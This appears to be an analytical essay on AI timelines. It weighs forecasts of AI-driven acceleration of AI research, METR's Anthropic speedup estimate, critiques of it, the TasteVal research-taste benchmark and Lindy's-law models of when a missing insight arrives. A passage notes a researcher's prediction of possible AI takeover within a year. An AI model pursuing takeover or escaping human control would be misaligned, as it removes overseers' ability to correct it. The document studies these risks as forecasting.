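In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up overall progress at least 1.7 times by November. This is partly because faster coding speeds up research only modestly in that model. With the settings Lifland described earlier in the year, coders ten times as fast would only double the speed of research, and speeding up overall progress 1.7 times requires research to be slightly more than twice as fast. Kokotajlo had put coding uplift at 2 in August and expected the extra speed to double every five months, which would have brought the uplift to about 2.5 by November.

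The remaining speedup would have to come from research taste, the model's other main source of it. Lifland and colleagues kept the model's existing settings and selected only the simulations that matched METR's estimates. In the typical selected simulation, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. The December 2025 forecast using Kokotajlo's settings had AI reaching that level in May 2030.

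The forecasters looked for the error in the model's parameter values and in its structure. They described the analysis as highly preliminary and drew no strong conclusions. Better taste is one possible explanation, with some support from the tests that had led Lifland to raise his estimates in August. But it is hard to reconcile with METR's observation that AI could not yet contribute much on its own to the most important parts of training. The model may also underestimate the effect of faster coding on research, or METR's estimate may be too high.

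The last possibility deserves more weight than a single figure suggests. If the pace was 1.3, the low end of METR's range, and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, the AI-driven pace was 1.24. That would be unsurprising, since Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. A forecaster who had some confidence in the old model should therefore settle on a figure somewhat below 1.7.

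### Dates for the superhuman researcher

Lifland and colleagues estimated the arrival of the SAR in several ways:

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Research taste, extended at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift reported by staff | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research automated | Late 2027 |
| Research speedup gained per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 |
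| AI Futures Model, filtered to a pace of 1.7 | February 2027 |

The first method is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. It assumes that AI's research taste keeps improving at the rate implied by the recent pace of progress, with no further acceleration, until it reaches the level of a SAR. It gives two dates, one that allows for uncertainty in the parameters and one that doesn't. The method is important because it predicts a SAR by the end of 2027 even if progress stays at the new pace, without a feedback loop to speed it up.

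The labour uplift method, which extends the staff's estimates along an exponential curve, gives the latest date in the table. The forecasters thought that an exponential might be too slow, but also that the staff might be too optimistic, so the two errors could partly cancel.

The third method used a graph from Anthropic showing how the share of its research tasks at each level of automation had changed over time. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, also from Anthropic, proposes publishing such figures regularly, along with data on the oversight of AI agents and the allocation of compute. Todd extended the same kind of data and concluded that Claude would be leading Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and could plausibly have automated nearly all of it by the end of that year. The method's weakness is that the last tasks may be much harder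 to automate than the first, which would be hard to predict from the trend in easier tasks.

The fourth method estimates the factor by which each point on the capabilities index raises the research speedup multiplier. That factor must have grown recently, because earlier gains in capability had sped up research so little. The forecasters extended this growth in a straight line, which puts the SAR in December 2027 if the staff's estimates of labour uplift are accurate. If there was no meaningful automation a year ago, the whole speedup happened within twelve months, so the growth was steeper and the date moves up to July.

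The method works only if this growth continues. Cunningham and colleagues had estimated that progress sustains itself once each index point raises research effort by about 15%, or 7% with a faster estimate of software progress. If AI had multiplied labour by ten over the last 29 points, research effort would have grown 3.5-fold under Greenblatt's rule, an average of only about 4.4% per point. The latest points may well have added more than the average, but the published figures don't show how much more.

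Davidson's toy model gives superintelligence in about a year if better software can keep accelerating progress without more chips. The forecasters inferred that a SAR would come before then. Whether software can do this is the point most in dispute, and earlier estimates of diminishing returns did not settle it because their ranges included values on both sides of the threshold.

The filtered model gives by far the earliest date, February 2027, because its surviving simulations start with better research taste and include further acceleration from automation. When the forecasters also required the simulations to match an AI-driven pace of 1.2 in May 2026, the SAR arrived later, since going from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower growth than the simulations that passed the first filter usually had. Filtering keeps only the least typical simulations, about 4% of the total, from a model that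 was already doubtful. If they reach 1.7 for the wrong reason, there is little reason to trust their dates for the SAR.

Together, the methods support a much earlier date than the August forecast, but they share most of their evidence. METR's estimate underlies several of them, the staff's self-reports appear in at least two, and nearly all the data come from one company. The forecasters concluded that a SAR will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. Their individual estimates of the chance that top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) will arrive before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. They published quickly because they thought the subject urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would overturn the main conclusions.

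### Ahead of the scenario or behind it

These dates put the forecasts back on roughly the schedule of *AI 2027*. According to Lifland and colleagues, an AI-driven pace of 1.7 is five months ahead of that scenario.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had found slower progress than the scenario predicted. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* checked its numerical predictions for 2025 and put progress at about 65% of the predicted speed. At that rate, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of taking up all of 2027. After allowing for slower growth in compute and staff, they put it between mid-2028 and mid-2030. By July, with more data, they had raised their estimate from 65% to about 75% of the predicted speed.

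The individual results varied widely:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, the scenario predicted 85% by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%.
- OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June.
- Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical simulation with the scenario's dates, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the faulty graph that the team had originally circulated.
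- The research speedup was behind schedule, mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025.

At 75% of the predicted speed, the nineteen months from April 2025 to November 2026 would cover about fourteen months of the scenario, leaving the world about five months behind. AI-driven acceleration, however, is now supposedly five months ahead of the scenario. Both can be true because the 75% figure averages over benchmarks, revenue, compute and other measures, while the five-month lead concerns only AI's effect on research. That effect matters more for the dates because it drives the scenario's later events, but it is much harder to measure than benchmark scores or revenue.

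### How other forecasters reacted

Cotra thought METR's findings pointed to much shorter timelines than most researchers outside the companies had expected. If each better model speeds up the work on the next, Cotra's simple extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the AI Futures Project's revision but put the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Without a deliberate slowdown, Mowshowitz would be surprised, though not shocked, if nobody had built something close to one by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz also worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as expected rather than possible.

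Mowshowitz thought the forecasters should have revised their views earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing rapid internal progress for months. Six weeks before METR's assessment, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had already estimated a speedup of at least 1.5. His criticism is fair for anyone who ignored the companies' statements, but there was some reason to wait for an outside judgement, because the companies had an interest in reporting rapid progress and their staff had overestimated AI's help before.

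The alignment researcher Paul Christiano went further than most. He predicted very rapid progress and a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months, and called for a pause in development. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Christiano, also accepts that progress has sped up, but now expects superintelligence by 2030.

### More chips for experiments

The economist Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but partly retracted his endorsement on 22 November. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experiment compute. If Anthropic had twice as much compute for experiments as its earlier trend implied, software progress would be 2^0.45 ≈ 1.37 times as fast under Greenblatt's rule. Overall progress would then be 1.24 times as fast, even without any help from AI.

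Such an increase is likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. It would also make METR's result easier to reconcile with earlier evidence. Under the same rule, a pace of 1.9 requires a labour uplift of about 4.7 if experiment compute stays on trend, but only 2.7 if it is twice the trend. The lower figure is close to Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 in July, which was based on Anthropic's code output.

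Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, later argued that AI's share falls below half once experiment compute grows in proportion to the uplift. This roughly follows from the exponents in Greenblatt's rule, by which labour then accounts for 55% of the acceleration in software on a logarithmic scale and compute for 45%. If labour and compute together explain METR's 80%, labour explains 44%.

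There is no public figure for how Anthropic's experiment compute has changed. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a data analysis for Epoch AI, Josh You puts the company's total spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The total doesn't show how much went to experiments or whether their share rose. If Anthropic bought more chips for its researchers because AI had made them more productive, one could argue that AI still caused the acceleration indirectly. But the distinction between AI's direct effect and the effect of more compute still matters for forecasts, because a company can't keep raising the share of its chips that it gives to experiments.

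Tadepalli's other main objection was that the labour uplift needed to explain METR's estimate is implausible. The earlier endorsement had relied on an uplift of 7. Matching a speedup by adding staff takes about the square of that speedup, so making researchers seven times faster is worth about as much as having 49 times as many. If the uplift were 7, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its AI. By Greenblatt's rule, it should also prefer losing 91% of its experiment compute to losing its AI. Tadepalli doubted that Anthropic's researchers would agree to either trade.

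OpenAI had asked its researchers a similar question. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to use the newest AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Both answers imply a labour uplift of about 1.3, which speeds up overall progress by only 10% to 12%. But these answers come from a different company, and 1.3 is only the uplift over GPT-5.2. The uplift over having no AI must be higher if GPT-5.2 helped at all. Tadepalli also expected a higher figure, though not one close to 7.

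METR measured progress on the kind of work AI companies do. The TED-AI forecast also requires the resulting system to master almost every other field, and METR's evidence has no bearing on that step, even if METR is right about the pace. Tadepalli noted that people with long timelines usually expect that step to be the difficult one, for instance because it requires collecting data from outside AI research.

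### Google DeepMind's different account

Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speedup in its own AI progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and greater investment in the organisation.

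Tadepalli saw further evidence in the success of two other Gemini models, Carbon and Neon. Six months earlier, Google DeepMind's public models had been far behind those of Anthropic and OpenAI. If better internal AI were the main source of progress, the two leaders should have pulled further ahead, yet Google DeepMind nearly caught up. This is a reasonable argument that AI labour has not been decisive so far, although a company with enough chips might catch up despite weaker internal AI.

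Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, gave a rather different impression in a late November interview. He called recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to help build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He may have been describing newer models than the October figures covered, or using the term loosely for any help from AI. The October report is based on measurements, so it is better evidence about the period it covers. But Google DeepMind assessed itself, whereas an outside team examined Anthropic, and no outside team has yet compared the two companies by the same method.

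## Whether the speedup extends to finding a new paradigm

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled applies only to well-specified tasks, and the search for a new paradigm isn't one. Nobody can describe the missing idea in advance, and its first version may perform worse than the mature methods it eventually replaces. A forecaster who uses METR's figure as the multiplier in the new-paradigm branch assumes that the speedup on well-specified tasks carries over to this search.

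### The case for two multipliers

People were already debating this assumption on LessWrong around the turn of 2025. Lifland had sketched an early version of the benchmarks-and-gaps argument, which ended with automated research engineering making algorithmic progress about five times as fast. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who expects AGI to work more like a brain than like an LLM, replied that RE-Bench tasks do not resemble the research in which people develop new concepts. He suggested that near-future AI might automate optimisation and similar work but be little use for the conceptual work that matters more. If AGI needs new concepts, there is a chicken-and-egg problem, because automating ingenuity itself takes ingenuity. Byrnes offered this as a possibility, not a prediction, and accepted that research lies on a spectrum from insight to grunt work. Another commenter pointed out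 that automation has been similarly uneven elsewhere, helping clockmaking far more than haircutting.

Thane Ruthenis, another sceptic on the forum, thought research was limited by experiment compute and by the judgment of senior researchers, so AI short of AGI might double its speed at most. Greenblatt replied that he meant labour, mostly engineering, which he thought AI could make ten times as productive with roughly current methods. Ruthenis accepted the distinction but still expected a factor of about 2, even for labour. In Ruthenis's view, AI could speed up routine programming and some system design, but it would not improve the ideas, and a few senior people would still have to think through which ones to pursue.

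The objection amounts to giving each kind of research its own multiplier. Let c be the share of the remaining work, measured in time at today's pace, that consists of finding new concepts. If AI makes that part n times as fast and everything else m times as fast, the whole goes faster by a factor of

1/[(1 − c)/m + c/n]

With m at 10, the results are:

| Conceptual share of the work | n = 1 | n = 1.5 | n = 3 |
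|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.1 | 4.1 | 6.3 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| 80% | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.5 |

The formula gives Ruthenis's limit of 2 when half the work is conceptual, AI doesn't help with that half, and the other half takes no time. The uplift measurements from 2025 and 2026 are mostly of m. In a mainly conceptual search, c and n matter much more, and nobody has a good estimate of either.

The limit of 2 on labour already looks too low as a forecast about ordinary AI research. Under Greenblatt's conversion rule, METR's central estimate implies a labour uplift of about 2.7 even if Anthropic had doubled its experiment compute. But METR measured progress on benchmarks, which Anthropic could have made without new concepts.

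### Replies from the optimists

Kokotajlo doubted that the line between old and new concepts would hold up. He wrote that AI experts had repeatedly named something LLMs could never do without a new paradigm, and that LLMs were doing it a year or two later. He also asked why the gap should take years to cross if research went five times as fast. One participant objected that LLMs' record of surprising people doesn't show that the current paradigm will reach AGI within a few years. That objection is right. Kokotajlo's question also assumes that the fivefold speedup would apply to finding a new paradigm, which Byrnes disputed.

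Lifland found it hard to separate conceptual work from engineering, because people often arrive at new concepts by running experiments. He guessed that very cheap experiments would substantially increase the number of paradigm shifts per year. He conceded that his forecasting method would be weaker if nearly all important progress came from such shifts, because steady benchmark gains would then be little help in judging how close the next shift was.

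Another commenter argued that published computer science and neuroscience are full of ideas nobody has followed up, and that automated researchers could pursue thousands of them. They could combine ideas from separate papers or try forgotten methods on modern hardware. Even with a low success rate per attempt, this should turn up many new concepts. It would also suit a laboratory that is short of chips, because trying many unfamiliar ideas on small models takes more researcher time and less compute than testing a minor change to a frontier model.

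One good historical test from the exchange is belief propagation, a method for calculating probabilities in a network of related variables. Byrnes had offered it as an insight that faster engineering would not have produced sooner, since Judea Pearl came up with it in 1982 but it could have run on a 1960s mainframe. The statistician Radford Neal then pointed out that Robert Gallager had published essentially the same algorithm in 1962, for decoding error-correcting codes. Neal had noticed the connection in 1996.

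Both sides can cite this example. An AI that read every paper with a given probability problem in mind might have found Gallager's method decades before Neal made the connection, which supports the case for loose threads. But people had to invent the method and then see that a trick for decoding messages was a general way of reasoning about probability. Byrnes seems right that more computers and programmers would not have helped much with either step.

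### Would a clumsy system be enough?

The chicken-and-egg problem disappears if AI can invent a better paradigm without already having the abilities that paradigm would provide. A commenter replying to Byrnes thought this was a real possibility. Much bigger LLMs might be clunky and unsuitable for many purposes, yet barely good enough to develop a more sensible architecture within another year or two. They could make up for poor learning by generating their own practice problems and retraining on them, at great but perhaps affordable expense. The commenter claimed only that nobody could confidently rule this out before trying it.

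In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 post, Kokotajlo made a similar argument about the two limitations he took most seriously, continual learning (learning from experience after training) and data efficiency. He would not be very surprised if AI had covered only a small fraction of the distance to human level on either. But he could imagine a company compensating for poor data efficiency by pooling what all its deployed agents learn, and for the lack of continual learning by using enormous file systems of notes, regular model updates and new training environments built on demand. He thought that scaled-up versions of current systems, with these substitutes, could plausibly automate almost all AI research, and that paradigm shifts would follow soon afterwards.

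The substitutes are a reasonable answer to the claim that AI must overcome these limits before it can automate research. The last step is weaker, because Kokotajlo gave no separate argument that the automated research would include conceptual research. Anyone who accepts Byrnes's distinction can therefore accept the automation and still expect a long wait for a new paradigm.

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expected LLMs to help researchers find the new paradigm, but only as another tool like PyTorch (a programming library for machine learning), arXiv (an archive of research papers) or Google. He thought the new paradigm would need so little computing power that one gaming graphics card might be enough to train a human-level AI from scratch. He also thought the people most likely to find it are those experimenting with toy models and publishing the results. If so, experiment compute would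 hardly limit the search, and the labour uplift would be a better multiplier than the research speedup measured at a large company. But the uplift would have to apply to thinking of new learning algorithms, and Byrnes doubted that it would.

### Eight tasks and a fixed programmer

Most of these arguments were made before anyone had directly measured how well AI designs research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provided a direct measurement in October 2026. Jaffe and Sherburn work at P-Zero Research, whose earlier tests Lifland had relied on in August.

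Two agents divide the work so that judgment can be measured separately from programming skill. The AI under test, called the Researcher, describes experiments in words and interprets the results but never writes experiment code. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports back. The eight open-ended tasks come from areas such as choosing training data, training small language models and defending models against hostile prompts. Each attempt may use up to 40 hours of chip time and 120 hours of elapsed time.

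Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. At least two attempted each task, with the same programming agent and budgets, and the best attempt became the baseline. The main measure is how much less compute the AI needs to reach a given score. If the expert used 40 hours of compute to reach it and the AI used 20, the AI's multiplier is 2.

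Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. Multipliers doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and have doubled about every three months since. Using two separate agents doesn't seem to distort the results much, because Opus 4.8 did about equally well when it also wrote the code.

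This is good evidence that AI speeds up research by more than typing faster. Given a problem and a way to score solutions, the best AI now chooses experiments more efficiently than capable specialists do. But the quality of the final result, measured against the experts' best scores, has improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. So most of the recent gain is in reaching expert-level results sooner, and much less is in surpassing them. Surpassing them probably matters more for finding a missing insight, because there is no existing solution to reach sooner.

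#### No inventions, by anyone

Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI search the literature to judge how original 540 of the models' final submissions were. It put each of them into one of four classes:

- Tuned submissions follow an existing recipe with better settings.
- Composed submissions combine published components in a new way.
- Modified submissions change the structure of at least one component.
- Invented submissions contain a component that does not exist in the literature.

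No submission was classed as Invented, and neither was any of the roughly 1,600 individual experiments from the most successful attempts, including failed and rejected ones. Composed was the most common class among submissions that were at least half as compute-efficient as the expert baseline.

The human experts didn't invent anything either, so this isn't proof that AI can't. Of the experts' submissions, 20% were Tuned, 72% Composed and 8% Modified. People apparently don't invent things when given forty hours on one chip and a score to maximise, so the test can't show whether AI is worse at it. Kokotajlo had also warned in the earlier forum debate that an ability can improve steadily for years while remaining too weak to produce a single visible success. There is a slight hint of such improvement here, since Modified submissions from AI were very rare before GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model from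 OpenAI.

How much the absence of inventions matters depends on what counts as a paradigm shift. One participant in the forum debate pointed out that the main components of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, had all appeared in earlier game-playing programs. The breakthrough was combining them and finding that the combination worked astonishingly well. By that standard, a Composed submission could start a new paradigm. Paradigms also vary in size. Astral Codex Ten's list of landmarks includes both the first neural networks of the 1950s and the step-by-step reasoning of 2024, and AI could well produce an advance like step-by-step reasoning long before one like the first neural networks.

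#### When nobody keeps score

The tasks come with a reliable score that takes under ten minutes to compute, which real research rarely has. To see how much this helps, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of the tasks. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the AI, because the human experts could see their scores. Opus 5.0 partly compensated by guessing what the hidden test measured and building its own version from public data.

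Finding a new paradigm would be even harder, because the researcher has to decide what is worth measuring as well as how to measure it. The best human experts began by checking how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check this, a weakness that could matter a great deal when early evidence is faint.

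*TastyBench*, another attempt to measure research taste, distinguishes strategic taste, which is choosing what problem to work on, from tactical taste, which is choosing how to approach it. TasteVal measures only tactical taste, but the search for a new paradigm depends heavily on strategic taste.

The closest thing to a test of strategic taste is TASTE, a benchmark from Anthropic in which an AI chooses between two proposals for AI safety research. Human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers about 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. This suggests that AI is behind people at choosing what to work on, but agreement with experts is a poor measure of the ability to find a new paradigm, because many experts may dislike a new idea at first and an AI that backed it would lose points.

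Jaffe and Sherburn applied their results to the AI Futures Model. If taste in frontier research improves as fast as it does on their tasks, the probability of a taste-only singularity rises from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moves from mid-2030 to late 2028. They called this a naive extrapolation and noted that progress on their tasks had so far come from shallow and moderate optimisation, and might slow if further gains required new ideas.

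### What the mathematical proofs add

Byrnes argued that a simple but powerful idea can stay hidden for a long time, and used the Riemann hypothesis as a comparison. Nobody had proved this famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, despite a million-dollar prize. In November 2026 it was proved with AI. His general point still holds, since the proof stayed hidden for more than a century and a half. But mathematicians had had Google and arXiv for decades without finding a proof, so the comparison of AI with earlier research tools now looks much less convincing.

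A result from October is closer to AI research because it concerns algorithms. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), by Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, refuted two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. One problem is finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, and the other is finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. The exponents in the running times fell only slightly, from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995, but computer scientists had relied on the assumption that they could not fall at all. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened.

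Results like these are hard to describe as mere tuning. They make it much less plausible that LLMs can't have ideas specialists have missed, and a forecaster who set n at 1 because they believed this should raise n.

It is less clear by how much, because mathematics has two advantages that the search for a paradigm lacks. The first is that somebody has already stated the question precisely. Before these proofs appeared, Ruthenis had argued that LLMs might automate formal mathematics without becoming good at new concepts, since they know far more theorems and tricks than any person and can consider more of them at once. On this view, deciding whether a given statement follows from the axioms is a different skill from inventing information theory. The argument's correct prediction counts in its favor, although one could use it to explain away almost any proof.

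The second advantage is cheap checking, which lets an AI succeed even if most of its attempts fail. Suppose one attempt in a thousand succeeds. If a computer can check each proof for a few cents, the failures cost almost nothing. If each attempt is a new learning algorithm that takes 1,000 hours of chip time to test, a success takes a million hours, or $2.5 million at the price Jaffe and Sherburn paid. A large company could afford that many times over, but it could not afford a thousand tests at the scale of a frontier model.

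The lesson from mathematics applies best if small experiments can show the missing idea's value. If Byrnes is right that the new paradigm needs very little compute, an automated search would be easier than he suggests. But he also expects the paradigm to look irrelevant until shortly before it becomes superintelligent. In that case, a search that keeps only the highest-scoring ideas would discard the right one along with the wrong ones.

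### Evidence that would settle more

The most convincing evidence would be an AI that chose its own problem and developed a learning method that researchers elsewhere adopted. The method's advantage should grow with the size of the training run, as the transformer's did in experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, since the advantage of most small improvements doesn't. When Ruthenis proposed a similarly dramatic test, the invention of a new field of science, Kokotajlo objected that by the time an AI passed it, there would probably be little time left to do anything about it.

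Some tests could give an earlier indication. Researchers could train a model only on material from before a known breakthrough, then see whether it finds that idea, or an equally good one, without hints about where to look. They could also run a version of TasteVal that lasts for months and lets participants choose the problem. Human experts would then sometimes invent something, and researchers could compare the AI's rate with theirs. Ruthenis suggested watching whether AI can solve harder and harder research problems by thinking for longer, and whether longer thinking helps much more than running many copies in parallel. An AI that builds up an understanding of a new subject should benefit from long, continuous thought, whereas one that recombines known tricks could do nearly as well with many short attempts.

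AI companies could provide evidence sooner by recording where their important ideas come from. They could note, for each major change to how they train their models, whether a person or an AI first proposed it, how many other proposals failed, and whether anyone had already defined the problem. If METR no longer found that AI needs people for the most important advances in training, that would be more informative about the new-paradigm branch than another doubling in the amount of code.

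## How much the speedup shortens the wait for a missing insight

Nobody knows how far the speedup in AI research extends to finding new concepts. The calculations in this section illustrate how much it would shorten the wait for a missing insight if it did, and they are not forecasts. They start from a guess at how long the insight would take without AI's help, then apply different speedups to that time.

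The guess comes from Alexander's May 2026 essay in Astral Codex Ten, a reply to people who argue that AGI must be far off because LLMs can never become AGI. Alexander accepts the claim about LLMs for the sake of argument but disputes that AGI must therefore be far off. He treats AI methods as a family tree and asks how far back AGI's branch splits from that of today's chatbots. The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks the first AGIs may still use deep learning, though not LLMs, so the missing advance would be about as big as the transformer. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects AGI to combine deep learning with something else, which suggests a split further back.

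Alexander estimates a median wait of nine years for an advance like the transformer and sixteen for one like deep learning, with a 25% chance that the first arrives within three years and the second within five. People who think LLMs can lead to AGI expect it at about that time anyway.

### Median waits

Suppose AI starts to speed up the search two years from now, and that the multiplier then stays constant. The arrival formula gives these median waits, in years from today:

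| Speedup from year 2 | Advance like the transformer | Advance like deep learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 16 |
| 1.7x | 6.1 | 10.2 |
| 3x | 4.3 | 6.7 |
| 5x | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| 25x | 2.3 | 2.6 |

The 1.7x is the AI-driven pace that the AI Futures Project inferred in November 2026. The 5x and 25x are the multipliers that *AI 2027* assumed for the superhuman coder and the Superhuman AI Researcher. The threefold figure comes from METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute. Forecasters in the study estimated the probability that effective compute would start growing three times as fast before 2029, although some seem to have understood the question differently.

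The 1.7x and 3x figures are speedups in overall progress, which includes gains from bigger training runs. If software supplies two-thirds of progress and hardware keeps growing at its old rate, the corresponding research speedups are about 2x and 4x. The medians then fall to 5.4 and 8.8 years with the 2x speedup, and to 3.8 and 5.5 years with the 4x speedup.

Most of the benefit comes from the first few-fold of speedup. For an advance like deep learning, going from no speedup to 3x saves more than nine years, while going from 5x to 25x saves just over two. An infinite speedup would save only another seven months, so whether automated researchers would be 25 or 250 times as fast makes only a few months' difference. Beyond a few-fold speedup, the insight's arrival date depends mostly on when the first stage occurs. A 25x speedup that starts in year 4.3 produces the insight no sooner than a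 5x speedup that starts in year 2.

Large multipliers matter even less if part of the search can't be sped up (Amdahl's law). If half of it can't, the medians stay at or above 5.5 and 9 years, however much the other half speeds up. A 5x speedup on the other half gives medians of 6.2 and 10.4 years, slightly worse than a 1.7x speedup on the whole search.

### From medians to probabilities

People making plans usually want to know the chance that something happens by a certain date. Lindy's law can supply one, because it implies a whole distribution as well as a median. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, works out which one. If the median remaining wait always equals the wait so far, then the chance of waiting until the total is three times the present age is one in three, until four times it is one in four, and so on. For an insight with an unaided median of T years, the chance that it arrives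 within x years' worth of research is therefore

x/(T + x)

Setting this to one quarter gives x = T/3, or 3 and 5.3 years, which matches Alexander's figures.

With a speedup, x has to count research rather than calendar time. Five years that include three years at 3x contain 2 + 3 × 3 = 11 years' worth of research, so for an advance like deep learning the chance is 11/27, or 41%. The same calculation for the other speedups gives these chances of finding the insight within five years:

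| Speedup from year 2 | Years' worth of research | Like the transformer | Like deep learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 36% | 24% |
| 1.7x | 7.1 | 44% | 31% |
| 3x | 11 | 55% | 41% |
| 5x | 17 | 65% | 52% |
| 25x | 77 | 90% | 83% |

If half the search can't be sped up, the chances can't rise above 47% and 33%.

The distribution of waiting times has a very long tail, which a moderate speedup shortens but doesn't remove. An advance like deep learning has a 25% chance of taking more than 48 years unaided. With a 3x speedup starting in year 2, it still has a 25% chance of taking more than 17 years. So even with a median wait of 6.7 years, there is a substantial chance that the advance won't come until the 2040s.

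#### How far to trust Lindy's law

Ord shows that Lindy's law can hold even if paradigms don't become more durable with age. Suppose the insight has the same chance of turning up every year, but nobody knows what that chance is. Each year without success is evidence that the chance is low, so the expected wait gets longer. If every chance from zero up to some maximum is equally plausible at the start, the result is approximately the distribution above. This holds only if the yearly chance could be very close to zero, so a forecaster who is sure that it exceeds some minimum should use a shorter tail.

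A more practical problem is that "Lindy's law" has more than one meaning. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot, who named it, said that the *average* remaining time equals the age so far, whereas Alexander used the median. Ord points out that the two can't both hold. On Mandelbrot's version, the chance of an arrival within x years is

1 − [T/(T + x)]²

and the median for an advance like deep learning is 6.6 years instead of 16. The five-year chance without any help from AI becomes 42%, slightly more than the median version gives with a threefold speedup. So the choice between two readings of the same rule of thumb matters as much as whether AI triples the speed of research.

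Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, objects to the whole approach. He argues against the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, who derived the same formula from the principle that we probably aren't observing something at a special moment in its life. Caves shows that this principle doesn't help predict how long a thing of known age will last. The prediction depends entirely on what the forecaster already believed about such durations, and Gott's formula is appropriate only if the thing has no identifiable time scale. In 1996, Gott applied it to the Chicago White Sox, who had last won baseball's World Series in 1917. The formula gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005, the year they did win, while assuming that about thirty clubs have equal chances each year gives 26%.

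AI research has some time scales of its own, but they suggest different waits. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* saw no compelling reason to expect a much better paradigm within five or ten years if LLMs fall short, since neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't worked out the brain's algorithm. Another commenter replied that researchers had only just become able to afford many experiments on the scale of a human brain. A training run of 3 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly the computation a brain does in a lifetime, cost about $200,000 in 2025 and should cost about $30,000 five years later. But the second commenter later put the chance of AGI within a decade at only about 20% if the current wave of progress fizzled out.

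Under the formula, a 20% chance in ten years means a median of 40 years. A threefold speedup from year 2 cuts this to 14.7 years, and a fivefold one to 9.6. The chance within five years rises from 11% to 22% or 30%. (This probably counts some of the benefit twice, since a forecast of the next decade made in 2025 would already have allowed for some help from AI.)

Byrnes estimated, with little confidence, that AGI would take 5 to 25 years, and he expected AI to be no more than an ordinary research tool in the meantime. The middle of that range is close to Alexander's sixteen years, but Lindy's law puts only 37% of the probability inside the range. People who study the problem seem to give less probability than Lindy's law does to both very short and very long waits.

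### Combining the two branches

Most forecasters aren't sure that an insight is missing at all. To combine the branches, this example makes four assumptions:

- There is a 50% chance that current methods suffice.
- If they do, there is an 80% chance of AGI within five years.
- If they don't, the missing advance is like deep learning, and AGI arrives as soon as somebody finds it.
- The speedup starts in year 2 and has the same size in both branches.

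The 80% is a round number that already includes whatever AI does to speed up that branch. The chance of AGI within five years is then half of 80% plus half of the figure in the previous table. The other columns repeat the calculation for somebody who gives current methods a 10% or 90% chance:

| Speedup from year 2 | 10% chance current methods suffice | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
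| None | 29% | 52% | 74% |
| 1.7x | 36% | 55% | 75% |
| 3x | 45% | 60% | 76% |
| 5x | 54% | 66% | 77% |

For someone undecided about whether LLMs will be enough for AGI, a threefold research speedup in the new-paradigm branch raises the probability of AGI within five years by about 8 percentage points, and a fivefold speedup raises it by about 14. Someone nearly certain that LLMs will be enough can ignore the speedup. It should matter most to sceptics about LLMs, because a fivefold speedup nearly doubles their probability of AGI within five years.

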